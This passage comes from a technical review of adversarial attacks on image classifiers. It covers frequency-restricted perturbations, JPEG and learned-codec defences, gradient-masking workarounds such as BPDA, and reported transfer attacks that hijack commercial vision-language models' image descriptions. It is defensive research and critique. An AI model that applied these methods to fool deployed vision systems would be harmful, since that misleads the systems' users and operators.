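times the effect of an equally strong random perturbation from the full spectrum. If the gradient's power were spread evenly, s would equal m/n and the factor would be 1, so the attacker would gain nothing. With s at 40% and m/n at 1/64, the factor is about 5.

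### Low frequencies against the 2017 defences

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested by experiment whether low frequencies matter or whether any small set of components would do. They compared four masks that all keep the same number of DCT coefficients, n × n out of 299 × 299, with n at 256, 128, 64 or 32. These are the masks for n = 128, which keeps 18% of the components:

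- The low mask keeps everything up to 64 cycles per image in each direction.
- The middle mask keeps components whose larger frequency, across or down, is between about 96 and 115 cycles.
- The high mask keeps components above about 135 cycles in at least one direction, where the limit is about 150.
- The random mask keeps randomly chosen rows and columns of coefficients.

The middle and high masks contain only very fine patterns, because each mask had to contain the same number of frequency components and most of an image's components are at high frequencies. The "middle" band would count as high in most studies.

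The attack, which won a competition at the 2017 NeurIPS conference, was a version of PGD with momentum, so each step also follows the direction of earlier steps. The targets were an undefended network, an adversarially trained network, and the competition's four best defences. Each of those defences alters the picture before an adversarially trained network classifies it. One cleans it with a trained denoiser, one resizes and pads it at random, one shears, shifts, zooms and rotates it, and one smooths it. The budget was the competition's 16/255, or 32/255 when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label, and each test used 1,000 pictures.

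The low mask beat the other three throughout. When Sharma and colleagues computed the perturbations on the adversarially trained network alone, it also beat the unrestricted attack by a wide margin against the four defences. These perturbations succeeded just as often with the winning defence, the denoiser, as without it. Perturbations computed on other networks gave a similar result, although in that setting attacks failed to force a particular wrong label, with or without a mask.

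Low-frequency perturbations were about as effective against the defended networks as against the undefended one. The defences had mainly weakened the unrestricted attack, so their apparent robustness depended on attackers using high frequencies.

Against the undefended network, the low-frequency mask gave no advantage. It made a white-box attack less effective, and perturbations made on other undefended networks transferred no better with it. An attacker who has the gradient already knows the best direction, so any mask only removes useful components. By the √s rule, a band with 40% of the gradient's power gives 63% of the full effect. These results are consistent with the query savings that Guo and colleagues found on an undefended ResNet-50, because an attacker who has to guess directions benefits from searching where good ones are common.

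At 16/255, people could see the low-frequency perturbations made with n = 128 or less, though they could still tell what the picture showed. They could not see the unrestricted perturbations. A limit on each pixel's change allows both a smooth patch of 16 grey levels and fine noise of the same strength, but people notice the patch much more easily. So it is fair to object that, at this budget, the low-frequency perturbations no longer meet the usual definition of an adversarial perturbation. At 4/255, however, Maiya and colleagues found that people could not see low-frequency perturbations on larger pictures.

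On CIFAR-10, restricting the attack to low frequencies made it weaker. An adversarially trained network misclassified 12.9% of the images without an attack and 54.6% under an unrestricted white-box attack at 8/255. The error rate fell to 46.4% when the attack could use only frequencies up to 8 cycles, and to 26.5% when the limit was 2 cycles. Sharma and colleagues suggest that such small images do not have a rich enough spectrum for the restriction to help the attack.

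### Dependence on the pictures

Maiya and colleagues studied this difference between datasets with ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet. They divided the frequencies into 64 bands, in the zig-zag order of a JPEG block, and called bands 0 to 32 low and 33 to 63 high. They measured which frequencies in the perturbation most affected the network's output during a PGD attack, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on the other two datasets.

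For the normally trained CIFAR-10 network, high frequencies had the most effect, and adversarial training moved the peak towards low frequencies. On ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, the effect already peaked at low to middle frequencies without adversarial training, and adversarial training only concentrated it further. Attacks restricted to a single frequency gave the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked better against the normal network, and low-frequency attacks worked better against the adversarially trained one. On the other two datasets, adversarial training made the network more robust at all frequencies, but the ranking of frequencies by attack success stayed much the same.

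Maiya and colleagues also trained networks on images with some frequencies randomly deleted. Deleting 90% of bands 0 to 15 lowered accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting the highest bands made little or no difference except on CIFAR-10. They conclude that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the dataset, and that the perturbations are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon.

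Part of this dependence on the dataset comes from measuring frequency in cycles per pixel, because the same frequency is seven times as many cycles per image in a 224-pixel-wide image as in a 32-pixel-wide one. Image size can't be the whole explanation, since Maiya and colleagues got similar results when they varied it. Krishnamachari and colleagues also found opposite sensitivities on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, whose images are the same size.

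The frequencies in an adversarial perturbation depend on the network as well as the images. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* reports that, on the same data, perturbations for a model that relies more on low frequencies have more low-frequency energy than those for a normal model. This fits the linear calculation, in which the best perturbation has the same spectrum as the network's gradient.

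The 2019 results did not settle whether robustness to low-frequency perturbations is inherently hard to achieve or whether adversarial training had rarely included such perturbations. Maiya and colleagues trained 64 networks per collection, each on perturbations at a single frequency, and attacked every network at every frequency. Networks resisted attacks at the frequencies they were trained on, including low ones. The weakness that Sharma and colleagues exploited therefore seems to come largely from the perturbations used in training.

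### Band-limited attacks in 2026

Qwen3-VL-2B, a newer vision-language model that answers written questions about a picture, is also vulnerable in both bands. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) attacked it using PGD with a budget of 8/255 on 400 multiple-choice questions. The attack succeeded on 81% of questions without a frequency restriction, 79% with low frequencies only and 82% with high frequencies only. With 400 questions, differences this small could easily be chance, so the test does not show that either band is better for the attacker. The description of the attack does not give the cut-off between the bands.

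In the same study, random noise in either band changed about half of the model's answers, while a slight shift of the picture changed only 6%. If the model's answers are this unstable under noise, the attack's high success rate in both bands is weaker evidence of how well it exploited each one.

In September 2026, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, proposed a method that avoids choosing a band by hand. They describe a perturbation by how strongly it matches each of a large set of Gabor patterns, which are short wave patterns with a position and a frequency. The patterns overlap, so there are more of them than pixels. The attack then solves

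maximise the loss at x + δ, subject to δᵀMδ ≤ ε²

where the matrix M adds up the squared matches and gives less weight to patterns that overlap heavily with the others. An ordinary budget that limits the sum of squares would set M to the identity matrix, so that every wave costs the same. Here some patterns cost more than others. Each step follows M⁻¹g instead of the gradient g, which favours patterns that raise the loss a lot for their cost. The attack can therefore combine broad and fine patterns.

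They computed perturbations on one network and tested them on others. These are the average success rates:

| | ImageNet, ordinary networks | ImageNet, defended networks | CIFAR-100, ordinary networks | CIFAR-100, defended networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gabor method | 74.5% | 63.4% | 96.5% | 85.1% |
| AutoAttack (works on pixels) | 33.6% | 30.9% | 90.1% | 44.4% |
| Fourier version of PGD | 32.8% | 32.1% | 74.2% | 46.0% |

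The gaps are large, but the perturbation budgets are hard to compare. The other two attacks could change each pixel by at most 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-100. Kouni and colleagues gave their own Gabor attack a set of allowed perturbations with the same volume. Two sets can have the same volume even if one reaches much further in some directions, so the Gabor attack may have changed some pixels by more than the others could. Also, AutoAttack is a standard test of white-box robustness and was not designed for transfer.

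The method does not fully remove the researcher's choice of frequencies either. The optimisation finds the best perturbation for a given M, but M depends on the Gabor patterns the researcher chooses, not on the network under attack.

### Do broad patterns transfer better to current models?

In transfer attacks, attackers often smooth the gradient because they think its fine detail is specific to the network they computed it on. Tianyi Wang, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Season*, found that smoothing can discard useful information. They computed perturbations on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and tested them on eight other undefended ImageNet networks. A standard attack with momentum succeeded 63.7% of the time on average, compared with 53.5% for one that smooths the gradient. With smoothing, success fell from 90% to 75% on a ResNet-101 and stayed at 29% on a vision transformer.

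Tianyi Wang and colleagues' method splits the gradient into a smooth part and fine detail, at roughly 42 cycles per image for a 224-pixel picture. It scales both parts to similar strength, directs the fine part mostly towards the background, and removes any overlap between the two before adding them. Combining it with the smoothing attack raised average success from 53.5% to 69.0%. The change was much smaller for stronger attacks and other source networks, between −0.6 and +3.6 points in a test with five convolutional source networks. They also report that the ResNet-50's gradient had 1.75 times as much energy at high frequencies as at low ones, while the ratio for a vision transformer was 0.88, which still puts nearly half of the transformer's gradient energy in the high band.

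Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, attacked commercial vision-language models that were current in the spring of 2026. They altered a picture so that a model would describe a different, chosen picture. They computed the perturbations on three versions of CLIP, with a budget of 16/255, and weakened each frequency in the gradient by the factor (1 − d)^1.5, where d runs from 0 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest. This is the success rate on 1,000 pairs of pictures, with and without the weakening:

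| Model | Full gradient | High frequencies weakened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.1% | 50.8% |

Weakening the high frequencies helped moderately on two models but not on Gemini, where the small drop may be due to chance. The attack still uses fine detail, because the sign step that follows the weakening restores some of it. Yuan and colleagues also aim for "high-frequency" features of the chosen picture, but they apply the DCT to the sequence of features that CLIP computes for the picture's patches. A high frequency there is a rapid change from one patch to the next, not a fine pattern in the pixels.

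## Does JPEG compression protect a classifier from attack?

The rounding step in JPEG compression undoes many small perturbations if the attacker did not expect compression. An attacker who does expect it can compute perturbations that survive the rounding, and a classifier given the compressed images then loses almost all its accuracy.

### What rounding does to a perturbation

The worked block is a smooth ramp plus a checkerboard of ±4 grey levels. JPEG at quality 50 removed the checkerboard, but quality 75 nearly doubled its largest coefficient, from 26.3 to 50. A broader pattern, 4 levels lighter in the left half of the block and 4 levels darker in the right half, survived even at quality 50 because it changes the lowest-frequency horizontal coefficient by 29.0, and the quantization step there is only 11.

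Each of these patterns is the strongest possible one for its coefficient. A perturbation with a budget of 4/255 can change a luminance coefficient by at most 26 to 32, depending on the coefficient, and these limits scale in proportion to the budget. In a flat grey block, all 64 coefficients start at 0, and an attacker can switch one on by changing it by more than half its quantization step. At quality 75, a budget of 1/255 is enough to switch on any one of 20 coefficients, and 5/255 is enough for any one of the 64. At quality 50, 4/255 is enough for 29 and 8/255 for 61.

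In less uniform blocks, a smaller perturbation can be enough to change the stored value. The ramp's coefficient S(0, 3) is −19.0, which the encoder stores as −1 because the quantization step is 16. Changing every pixel in the block by one grey level, in the right pattern, lowers the coefficient by 7.2 to −26.2. The encoder then stores −2, and the decoded coefficient changes from −16 to −32.

These jumps roughly balance the cases where the decoded coefficient doesn't change. If a coefficient is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding boundaries, and an attacker shifts it by d, which is less than the rounding step Q, it crosses a boundary with probability d/Q. The decoded coefficient then moves by Q, so the average change is d, the same as the attacker's shift. Rounding therefore weakens a perturbation on average only where the image's own coefficients are close to 0, which are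 mostly the high-frequency coefficients in smooth areas. Elsewhere, it makes the perturbation noisier without weakening it.

### Defences against attackers who did not expect them

In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) reasoned that image collections consist of JPEG files, so a perturbation probably turns a picture into one that JPEG would never produce. Compressing the picture again might return it to the kind that JPEG does produce. They attacked OverFeat, a convolutional network from 2013, with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single PGD step as large as the budget allows. Then they compressed the attacked pictures at quality 75.

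On unaltered pictures, the network gave its top label an average probability of about 0.6. A perturbation of 1/255 lowered that probability to below 0.15, and compression brought it back to just over 0.4. At 5/255 and 10/255, compression made almost no difference. This agrees with the count for a flat block, where the larger budgets can make every coefficient nonzero.

Dziugaite and colleagues also checked whether any noise of the same strength would help. They took the pixel changes that JPEG made, shuffled them to random positions and added them to the attacked picture. The original label's probability fell a little further, so the recovery seen with JPEG depends on where it changes the pixels and in which direction. They concluded that compression alone could not guard against attacks.

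Later defences combined JPEG with retraining and voting. In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) retrained a small network once at each of nine JPEG qualities from 100 to 20, which they called "vaccination". Each of the nine resulting networks then classified nine compressed versions of a picture, and the majority of the 81 votes decided the label. On CIFAR-10, a one-step attack with a budget of about 5/255 lowered the original network's accuracy from 83% to 29%, and the vote raised it to 80%. On German traffic signs, with a budget of about 20/255, the vote raised accuracy from 41% to 73%. The attacker had computed the perturbations on the original network alone.

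The same group's next defence, which Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018), in *SHIELD*, tested on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, needed only four votes. It compresses every 8 × 8 block at a quality drawn at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80, and passes the picture to four ResNet-50s retrained at those qualities. These are some of the accuracies, again for attacks that ignore the defence:

| Defence | No attack | DeepFool | Iterated attack, 4/255 | One-step attack, 4/255 |
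| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.6% | 9.8% | 7.5% | 18.4% |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 75.0% | 74.4% | 52.5% | 44.0% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 72.3% | 71.9% | 61.5% | 50.5% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7% | 67.3% | 62.4% | 55.8% |
| SHIELD | 72.1% | 71.9% | 65.6% | 59.3% |

DeepFool is an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error. Das and colleagues explain its collapse under compression by frequency, since such faint perturbations lie in the high frequencies that quantization destroys. The row for quality 100 makes this doubtful. At that setting every step is 1, so rounding changes each coefficient by at most half a unit, whatever its frequency, and yet accuracy recovers almost completely. A likelier reason is that DeepFool stops as soon as the picture has crossed the boundary between two labels. Nearly any disturbance can push it back. (JPEG's averaging of colour over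 2 × 2 pixels may also contribute, as the group suggested in 2017.)

In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) compared JPEG at quality 75 with four other ways to clean a picture, using ImageNet. The attacker knew the network's weights but not the defence. The two strongest defences were more drastic than JPEG. One rebuilds the simplest picture consistent with a random sample of pixels, and the other pieces the picture together from patches of clean photographs. In *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) kept JPEG but made the encoder adaptive. They reported that this greatly weakened the attacks they tried while preserving visual quality.

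JPEG2000, a later format, applies a wavelet transform to the whole picture and so avoids visible block edges. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel, 2018) compared the two formats on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. A one-step attack at 5/255 reduced the network's accuracy to 22%. At the strongest compression their software allowed, JPEG2000 raised accuracy to 63% and JPEG to 48%. But the JPEG2000 files were about 5 kilobytes and the JPEG files 9 to 11.5, so JPEG2000 also compressed the pictures more. When Aydemir and colleagues matched the formats by pixel error, neither was consistently better.

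### How attackers got gradients through the rounding

Rounding has no useful gradient, which the designers of these defences saw as a strength. Guo, Rana and colleagues wrote that a defence should ideally be non-differentiable and perhaps random, so that even an attacker who knows it will struggle. But a defence can make the perturbations that fool a network hard to find by following gradients without removing them. Researchers call this gradient masking, and an attacker can defeat it by getting a usable gradient from somewhere else.

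Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, had already shown how to do this for JPEG before SHIELD appeared. Every other step of JPEG is a sum, an average or a multiplication, so only rounding needs a substitute. They used the approximation that Luo and colleagues later used to train their tables:

smooth(x) = round(x) + (x − round(x))³

which never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125. Its slope is 3(x − round(x))². The slope is 0 at whole numbers and rises to 0.75 halfway between them, so the attacker gets the strongest signal for coefficients that a small push would tip over a boundary. The attack runs as usual through this imitation of JPEG, and the defender's real JPEG encoder then compresses the result.

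A perturbation made this way may suit only one quality factor, because another quantization table puts the rounding boundaries elsewhere. Shin and Song therefore also attacked four copies of the network at once, one without JPEG and three behind JPEG at qualities 75, 50 and 25. They combined the gradients with the weights

weight of copy i = 1 − exp(Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ)

where Lᵢ is the loss of copy i. Copies that the perturbation does not yet fool have a low loss and so get more weight. These are the accuracies of a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, for an iterated attack with a budget of 3/255:

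| Perturbation computed on | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 70.7% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| The network without JPEG | 0.2% | 9.5% | 30.4% | 44.2% |
| The network behind JPEG at quality 50 | 23.3% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 45.9% |
| All four copies | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 10.6% |

JPEG at quality 50 seemed to protect 30% of the pictures, but an attacker who knew the setting reduced that to less than 1%. Keeping the quality secret would have helped against the attack tuned to quality 50, because accuracy under that attack was still 46% at quality 25. The joint attack removes most of that advantage. It also works when the attacker wants one particular wrong label, raising the success rate from 0.1% to 69.1% with a budget of 7/255 and JPEG at quality 25.

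Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, generalized the idea to defences that are hard to imitate with a formula. Their method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the real defence when computing the network's answer and a simple substitute when computing the gradient. For JPEG, the substitute can return the picture unchanged, since a compressed picture looks much like the original. The attacker compresses the picture, computes the gradient at the compressed version and applies it to the uncompressed one. Of the nine defences they studied from one leading conference that year, seven relied on some form of masking, according to a 2018 blog summary with the same title.

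SHIELD's random choice of quality did not protect it either. Das and colleagues had noted that Shin and Song tested their attack on only 1,000 pictures and that it might fail against a randomized defence. A year later, five of SHIELD's designers and one other researcher tested this in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019). They used the smooth version of JPEG and averaged the outputs over all four qualities and all four networks, so that the perturbation would work whichever qualities the defence drew. With a budget of 16/255 and 20 steps of PGD, SHIELD classified only 17 of 1,000 pictures correctly. It gave 643 of the 1,000 the label the attacker wanted, which was the one to which the networks had given the lowest probability.

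Cornelius and colleagues suspected that the four networks were too similar because all of them started from the same trained weights. Training them from scratch lowered the average similarity of their weights from 0.64 to 0.42 (where 1 means identical) and the attacker's success rate at producing a chosen label from 64.3% to 48.9%. Using more varied networks therefore helped modestly. The remaining 51.1% of pictures weren't necessarily classified correctly, because a picture that misses the attacker's label can still get another wrong one.

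Feature Distillation, a 2019 defence, redesigned JPEG's quantization to suit a network and remove perturbations. It reported a defence efficiency of about 60% against BPDA and said the method reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most 1%, but acknowledged that it was not immune to attack.

People now use the same techniques to make perturbations survive the compression that social networks apply to uploaded pictures. In *MetaCloak-JPEG*, Fardin, Alam and colleagues (2026) add perturbations to photographs of faces so that an image generator cannot learn to imitate the person. They found that JPEG at quality 50 preserves at least 95% of the energy in the lowest frequencies but only 56.5% in the high ones. They therefore optimise the perturbation through JPEG at varying qualities and treat rounding as no change when they compute gradients. Their perturbations beat an older method at all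 nine quality settings they tried. The evidence is thin because it comes from four pictures and from a training loss instead of generated faces. They also overlook Shin and Song when they claim to be the first to send gradients through JPEG for this kind of purpose.

### A defence with five different scores

How robust JPEG appears depends almost entirely on the attack. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, put JPEG in front of a ResNet-50 that classified 70.3% of compressed but unattacked ImageNet pictures correctly, and then attacked it in five ways:

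| How the attacker treats JPEG | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tries only to make JPEG distort the picture | 68.7% | 64.8% |
| Ignores it and attacks the network alone | 65.7% | 60.8% |
| Compresses, but computes gradients as if JPEG changed nothing | 18.7% | 10.0% |
| Computes gradients through a smooth version of JPEG | 8.7% | 5.2% |
| Computes gradients through a network trained to imitate JPEG | 5.2% | 0.2% |

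Only the lowest accuracy in each column indicates how safe the classifier is, because an attacker can choose the best method. Even 5.2% is an overestimate. When Räber and colleagues ran the smooth version for 400 steps instead of 10, on 5,000 pictures, accuracy fell to 1.4% at 2/255 and 0.3% at 4/255. A vision transformer behind JPEG did worse than the ResNet-50 under the best of the five attacks, with 0.9% accuracy at 4/255.

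When Räber and colleagues tested repeated JPEG compression, which had looked like an improvement in earlier work, the extra rounds did little more than hide the gradient from the attacker. They compressed each picture 50 times and attacked with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 67.9% when the attacker also computed gradients through 50 rounds, but it fell to 7.1% when the attacker computed them through just one, close to the 5.5% for a picture compressed once.

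### Codecs that invent realistic detail

Some compression methods held up better than JPEG in these tests. A learned codec is a pair of neural networks, one that compresses pictures and one that restores them. Training usually minimises

loss = file size + λ · distortion − β · realism

Distortion is the difference between the restored picture and the original. Realism is how closely the restored pictures, as a group, resemble real photographs. The two can conflict. If the compressed file no longer contains the details of a tree's leaves, the restored picture with the least distortion shows a green blur, while a realistic one shows invented leaves.

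Räber and colleagues compared codecs with low and high realism. Two of them, called MRIC and CRDR, have an adjustable setting for it. HiFiC is a more realistic relative of the codec Hyperprior. These are the ResNet-50's accuracies, with the lowest result from any attack on each codec:

| Codec | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
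| HiFiC | 61.5% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 16.3% | 8.6% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 34.5% | 21.2% |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.8% | 26.7% | 12.2% |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.1% | 39.0% | 21.1% |

They give two reasons why realism might help. A realistic picture contains no artefacts of the kind that confuse a network trained on ordinary photographs, and the invented detail may cover up what remains of the perturbation. The first reason clearly explains part of the benefit, because the realistic settings also have higher accuracy without an attack. We can allow for this by dividing each accuracy under attack by the accuracy without one. With MRIC, the classifier keeps 62% of its correct answers at 4/255 with high realism and 51% with low realism. With CRDR, it keeps 56% and 35%. The advantage of high realism shrinks for MRIC but doesn't disappear, so fewer artefacts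 on clean pictures can't explain all of it.

It's harder to say how much of the remaining robustness is real. For example, Hyperprior kept 78.8% accuracy at 4/255 when the attacker used its true gradient, but only 1.0% when the attacker used a network that imitates it. Replacing the true gradient with random numbers didn't change the first result, so the true gradient contained no usable information.

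Räber and colleagues argue that realism does not work this way. For CRDR, attacks using the true gradient were the best or nearly the best at 4/255, and the loss was about equally uneven around attacked pictures at low and high realism (standard deviations of 0.33 and 0.32). However, both values are about six times that of the network without a codec, so both settings probably hide the gradient to some extent. In their abstract, the researchers deny that gradient masking explains the robustness, but they acknowledge in the appendix that CRDR still has some masking that PGD does not fully overcome.

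Longer attacks also lower accuracy considerably. With high realism, CRDR's accuracy at 4/255 was 36.1% after 10 steps of PGD, 20.8% after 100 and 19.2% after 400. At 8/255 it fell from 24.4% to 6.5%. Accuracy at 4/255 had nearly levelled off by the end, so some robustness may survive this particular attack. Low realism left 7.7% at the same budget, so the advantage of realism persisted. MRIC's 39.0%, the best result in the table, is best read as an upper limit, because the attack ran for only 10 steps and nobody attacked MRIC through an imitating network.

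Adversarial training remains the stronger defence. Räber and colleagues tested 11 of the best adversarially trained ImageNet networks from RobustBench, a public ranking. Without any codec, these kept 58% to 71% accuracy under attack at 4/255. They are larger and newer than a ResNet-50, so the comparison overstates the gap between adversarial training and compression. Adding CRDR with high realism lowered each network's accuracy by 4 to 6 points, so combining the codec with adversarial training gave no further protection.

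The study left out codecs based on diffusion models, which produce the most realistic pictures, because attacking them takes too much computation. In a small test of a related defence, which cleans pictures with a diffusion model but does not compress them, accuracy fell to about 20% at 8/255, so diffusion codecs may not resist attack either. That test covered only 64 pictures and took two days on two A100s, a powerful type of graphics processor, so such defences may not have been properly tested because the attacks are so slow.

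### Does compression make later attacks stronger?

An attacker might also alter a picture after it has been compressed, for example by a website, in which case JPEG never rounds the perturbation. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, claim that compression makes a classifier easier to attack in this situation. They compress a picture, perturb the decoded pixels and pass them to the network. In their main example, a one-step attack with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255) lowers a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 23.4% for original pictures and 8.5% for compressed ones.

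The paper's tables do not support this comparison. In the main CIFAR-100 results, accuracy under the one-step attack with a budget of 0.03 is 10.0% on original pictures, not 23.4%, and 8.5% on compressed ones. A separate test of different budgets lists the same two accuracies under 0.06. The reported pixel error shows that 0.03 is correct. Changing every pixel by ε gives a peak signal-to-noise ratio of −20 · log₁₀ ε decibels, which is 30.5 for 0.03 and 24.4 for 0.06, and the paper reports 30.2 for the attack on original pictures. The 23.4% probably comes from a smaller budget.

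With equal budgets, the differences for the one-step attack are small (the budgets are as the paper labels them):

| Budget | Original pictures | Compressed pictures | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 42.1% | 38.2% | 3.9 points |
| 0.04 | 22.8% | 19.5% | 3.3 points |
| 0.06 | 10.0% | 8.5% | 1.6 points |
| 0.08 | 4.5% | 3.8% | 0.7 points |

Evans and colleagues write that the gap grows with the budget, but it shrinks.

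Other comparisons in the paper use attacks of different strengths. By default, PGD had a budget of 2/255 and 5 steps on original pictures, but about 5/255 and 10 steps on compressed ones. On ImageNet, the one-step attacks had signal-to-noise ratios of about 14 decibels on original pictures and about 31 decibels on compressed ones, so the attacked pictures differed from the originals by very different amounts.

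Part of the remaining difference must come from compression itself, which causes errors before any attack begins. The paper doesn't report the ResNet-18's accuracy on compressed but unattacked CIFAR-100 pictures. The network classifies 79.3% of the original pictures correctly. If compression alone lowered this to between 67% and 72%, the one-step attack would remove the same share of correct answers with or without compression, and there would be no amplification. A loss of that size is plausible, since the normal CIFAR-10 network tested by Yin and colleagues lost an average of 16 points across five strengths of JPEG compression. For ImageNet, Evans and colleagues report accuracy after compression alone, but their default for that test is quality 25, while the attacks use quality 55.

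The results for stronger attacks are mixed. With PGD at the smallest budget, compression lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy from 28.5% to 22.1%. Compression alone, without an attack, would have to lower accuracy by about 18 points to explain that drop. But in the main CIFAR-100 results, the ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD was 0.01% on original pictures and 4.7% on compressed ones, so compression weakened the attack rather than amplifying it.

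The best evidence that compression makes networks more sensitive to attack comes from adversarially trained networks. On six of them, accuracy under the same attacks at 8/255 was 4 to 9 points lower for compressed pictures than for originals. JPEG alone usually lowers such networks' accuracy only a little, by about 2 points in Yin and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10. But compression changes the picture before the attack begins, so the total change from the original can exceed 8/255. The damage from compression and the damage from the attack, added together, would produce this result even if compression did not make the network more sensitive.

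Evans and colleagues attribute amplification to "decision space reduction", in which compression shrinks the region around a picture where the network gives the right label. They sampled these regions around 100 pictures and found that the share labelled correctly fell as JPEG quality decreased. But they altered each picture before compressing it, whereas their attack compresses first. They also chose pictures that the network classified correctly before compression, so some of the decline again reflects errors from compression alone.

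Their mathematical argument has its inequality the wrong way round. Let m be the network's margin on a compressed picture, meaning the score of the right label minus the highest other score. Suppose that the margin changes by at most L₁ per unit of change in the compressed picture, and that the compressed picture changes by at most L₂ per unit of change in the original. Functions with such a limit are called Lipschitz. A perturbation δ then lowers the margin by at most L₁L₂‖δ‖, and it cannot change the label unless

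L₁L₂‖δ‖ ≥ m, or ‖δ‖ ≥ m / (L₁L₂)

Every perturbation smaller than m/(L₁L₂) is harmless, so the safe distance r is at least m/(L₁L₂). The paper instead states this value as a maximum, r ≤ m/(L₁L₂). But a guaranteed minimum can fall while the true safe distance stays the same or grows. For example, if the margin m is 1 and L₁L₂ is 2, the formula guarantees safety up to 0.5, but a network whose margin falls by only 0.25 per unit of perturbation is safe up to 4.

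The formula also does not fit JPEG or the attack. Rounding has no finite L₂ at its boundaries, where an arbitrarily small change in a pixel can move a coefficient by a whole step. The formula includes L₂ only because it covers perturbations made before compression, while Evans and colleagues' attacker acts after compression.

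## Does shifting a model towards low frequencies make it robust?

JPEG removes fine detail before the picture reaches the network, but an attacker who expects this can get around it. Another approach is to train the network not to use fine detail. Fine patterns are weaker than broad ones in photographs, so a smaller change is enough to alter them.

In the cat-and-dog model from earlier, ignoring the fine wave makes a typical cat more than three times as hard to misclassify, without reducing accuracy. The original model's score is (broad − 20) + 5 × fine. A typical cat has a broad wave of strength 30 and a fine wave of strength 1, so it scores 15, and the smallest change that brings the score down to 0 has size 15/√(1² + 5²) = 2.9. A model that uses only the broad wave gives the same cat a score of 10, so an attacker has to change the wave by 10. Both models are right 90% of the time.

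However, a real network may respond more strongly to broad patterns once it stops responding to fine ones. Suppose the gradient of its loss has power 1 at low frequencies and 9 at high ones. A small perturbation of size ε can then raise the loss by up to ε√10. If training removes only the high-frequency part, an attacker can raise the loss by at most ε, about a third as much. But if the low-frequency power also grows from 1 to 10, the attacker can again raise the loss by ε√10, now using only broad patterns.

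### Better on noise, worse in fog

Common corruptions are an easier test than attacks, because nobody adapts them to the network. Yin and colleagues tested differently trained CIFAR-10 networks on 15 corruptions at five strengths each. To classify a corruption by frequency, they subtracted the original pictures from the corrupted ones and took the spectrum of the difference. Compared with a photograph, noise has much of its energy at high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mostly change the low ones. These are some of the accuracies:

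| | Normal training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 96% | 94% | 87% | 92% | 97% |
| Speckle noise | 70% | 92% | 82% | 75% | 81% |
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 79% | 82% | 89% | 88% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 82% | 95% |
| Reduced contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 69% | 95% |
| Average of all 15 | 77% | 83% | 81% | 83% | 86% |

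Training with Gaussian noise, adversarial training and a low-pass filter all make a network less sensitive to high frequencies. All three raised accuracy under speckle noise and blur but lowered it under fog and reduced contrast. In a more direct test, Yin and colleagues added strong noise that contained only waves of up to 1 cycle per image in each direction. The normal network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained and adversarially trained ones.

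Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on how we average. It raised average accuracy from 77% to 81%, but it also raised mean corruption error from 100 to 108. This measure divides a network's error on each corruption by the normal network's error before averaging, so the normal network scores 100 by definition. Under changed brightness, adversarial training raised the error rate from 5% to 13%, which is 2.6 times the normal network's error. On speckle noise, where it improved accuracy by a large amount, its error was still 0.6 times the normal network's.

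The same trade-off appeared on ImageNet. Training with noise raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 45% to 70% but lowered it under fog from 57% to 47%. A filter that removed only the average brightness and the exactly horizontal and vertical waves raised accuracy under fog to 65%. This agrees with the texture experiments of Şirin and colleagues, in which removing a few of the lowest components helped greatly in fog.

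### Noise with the spectrum of fog

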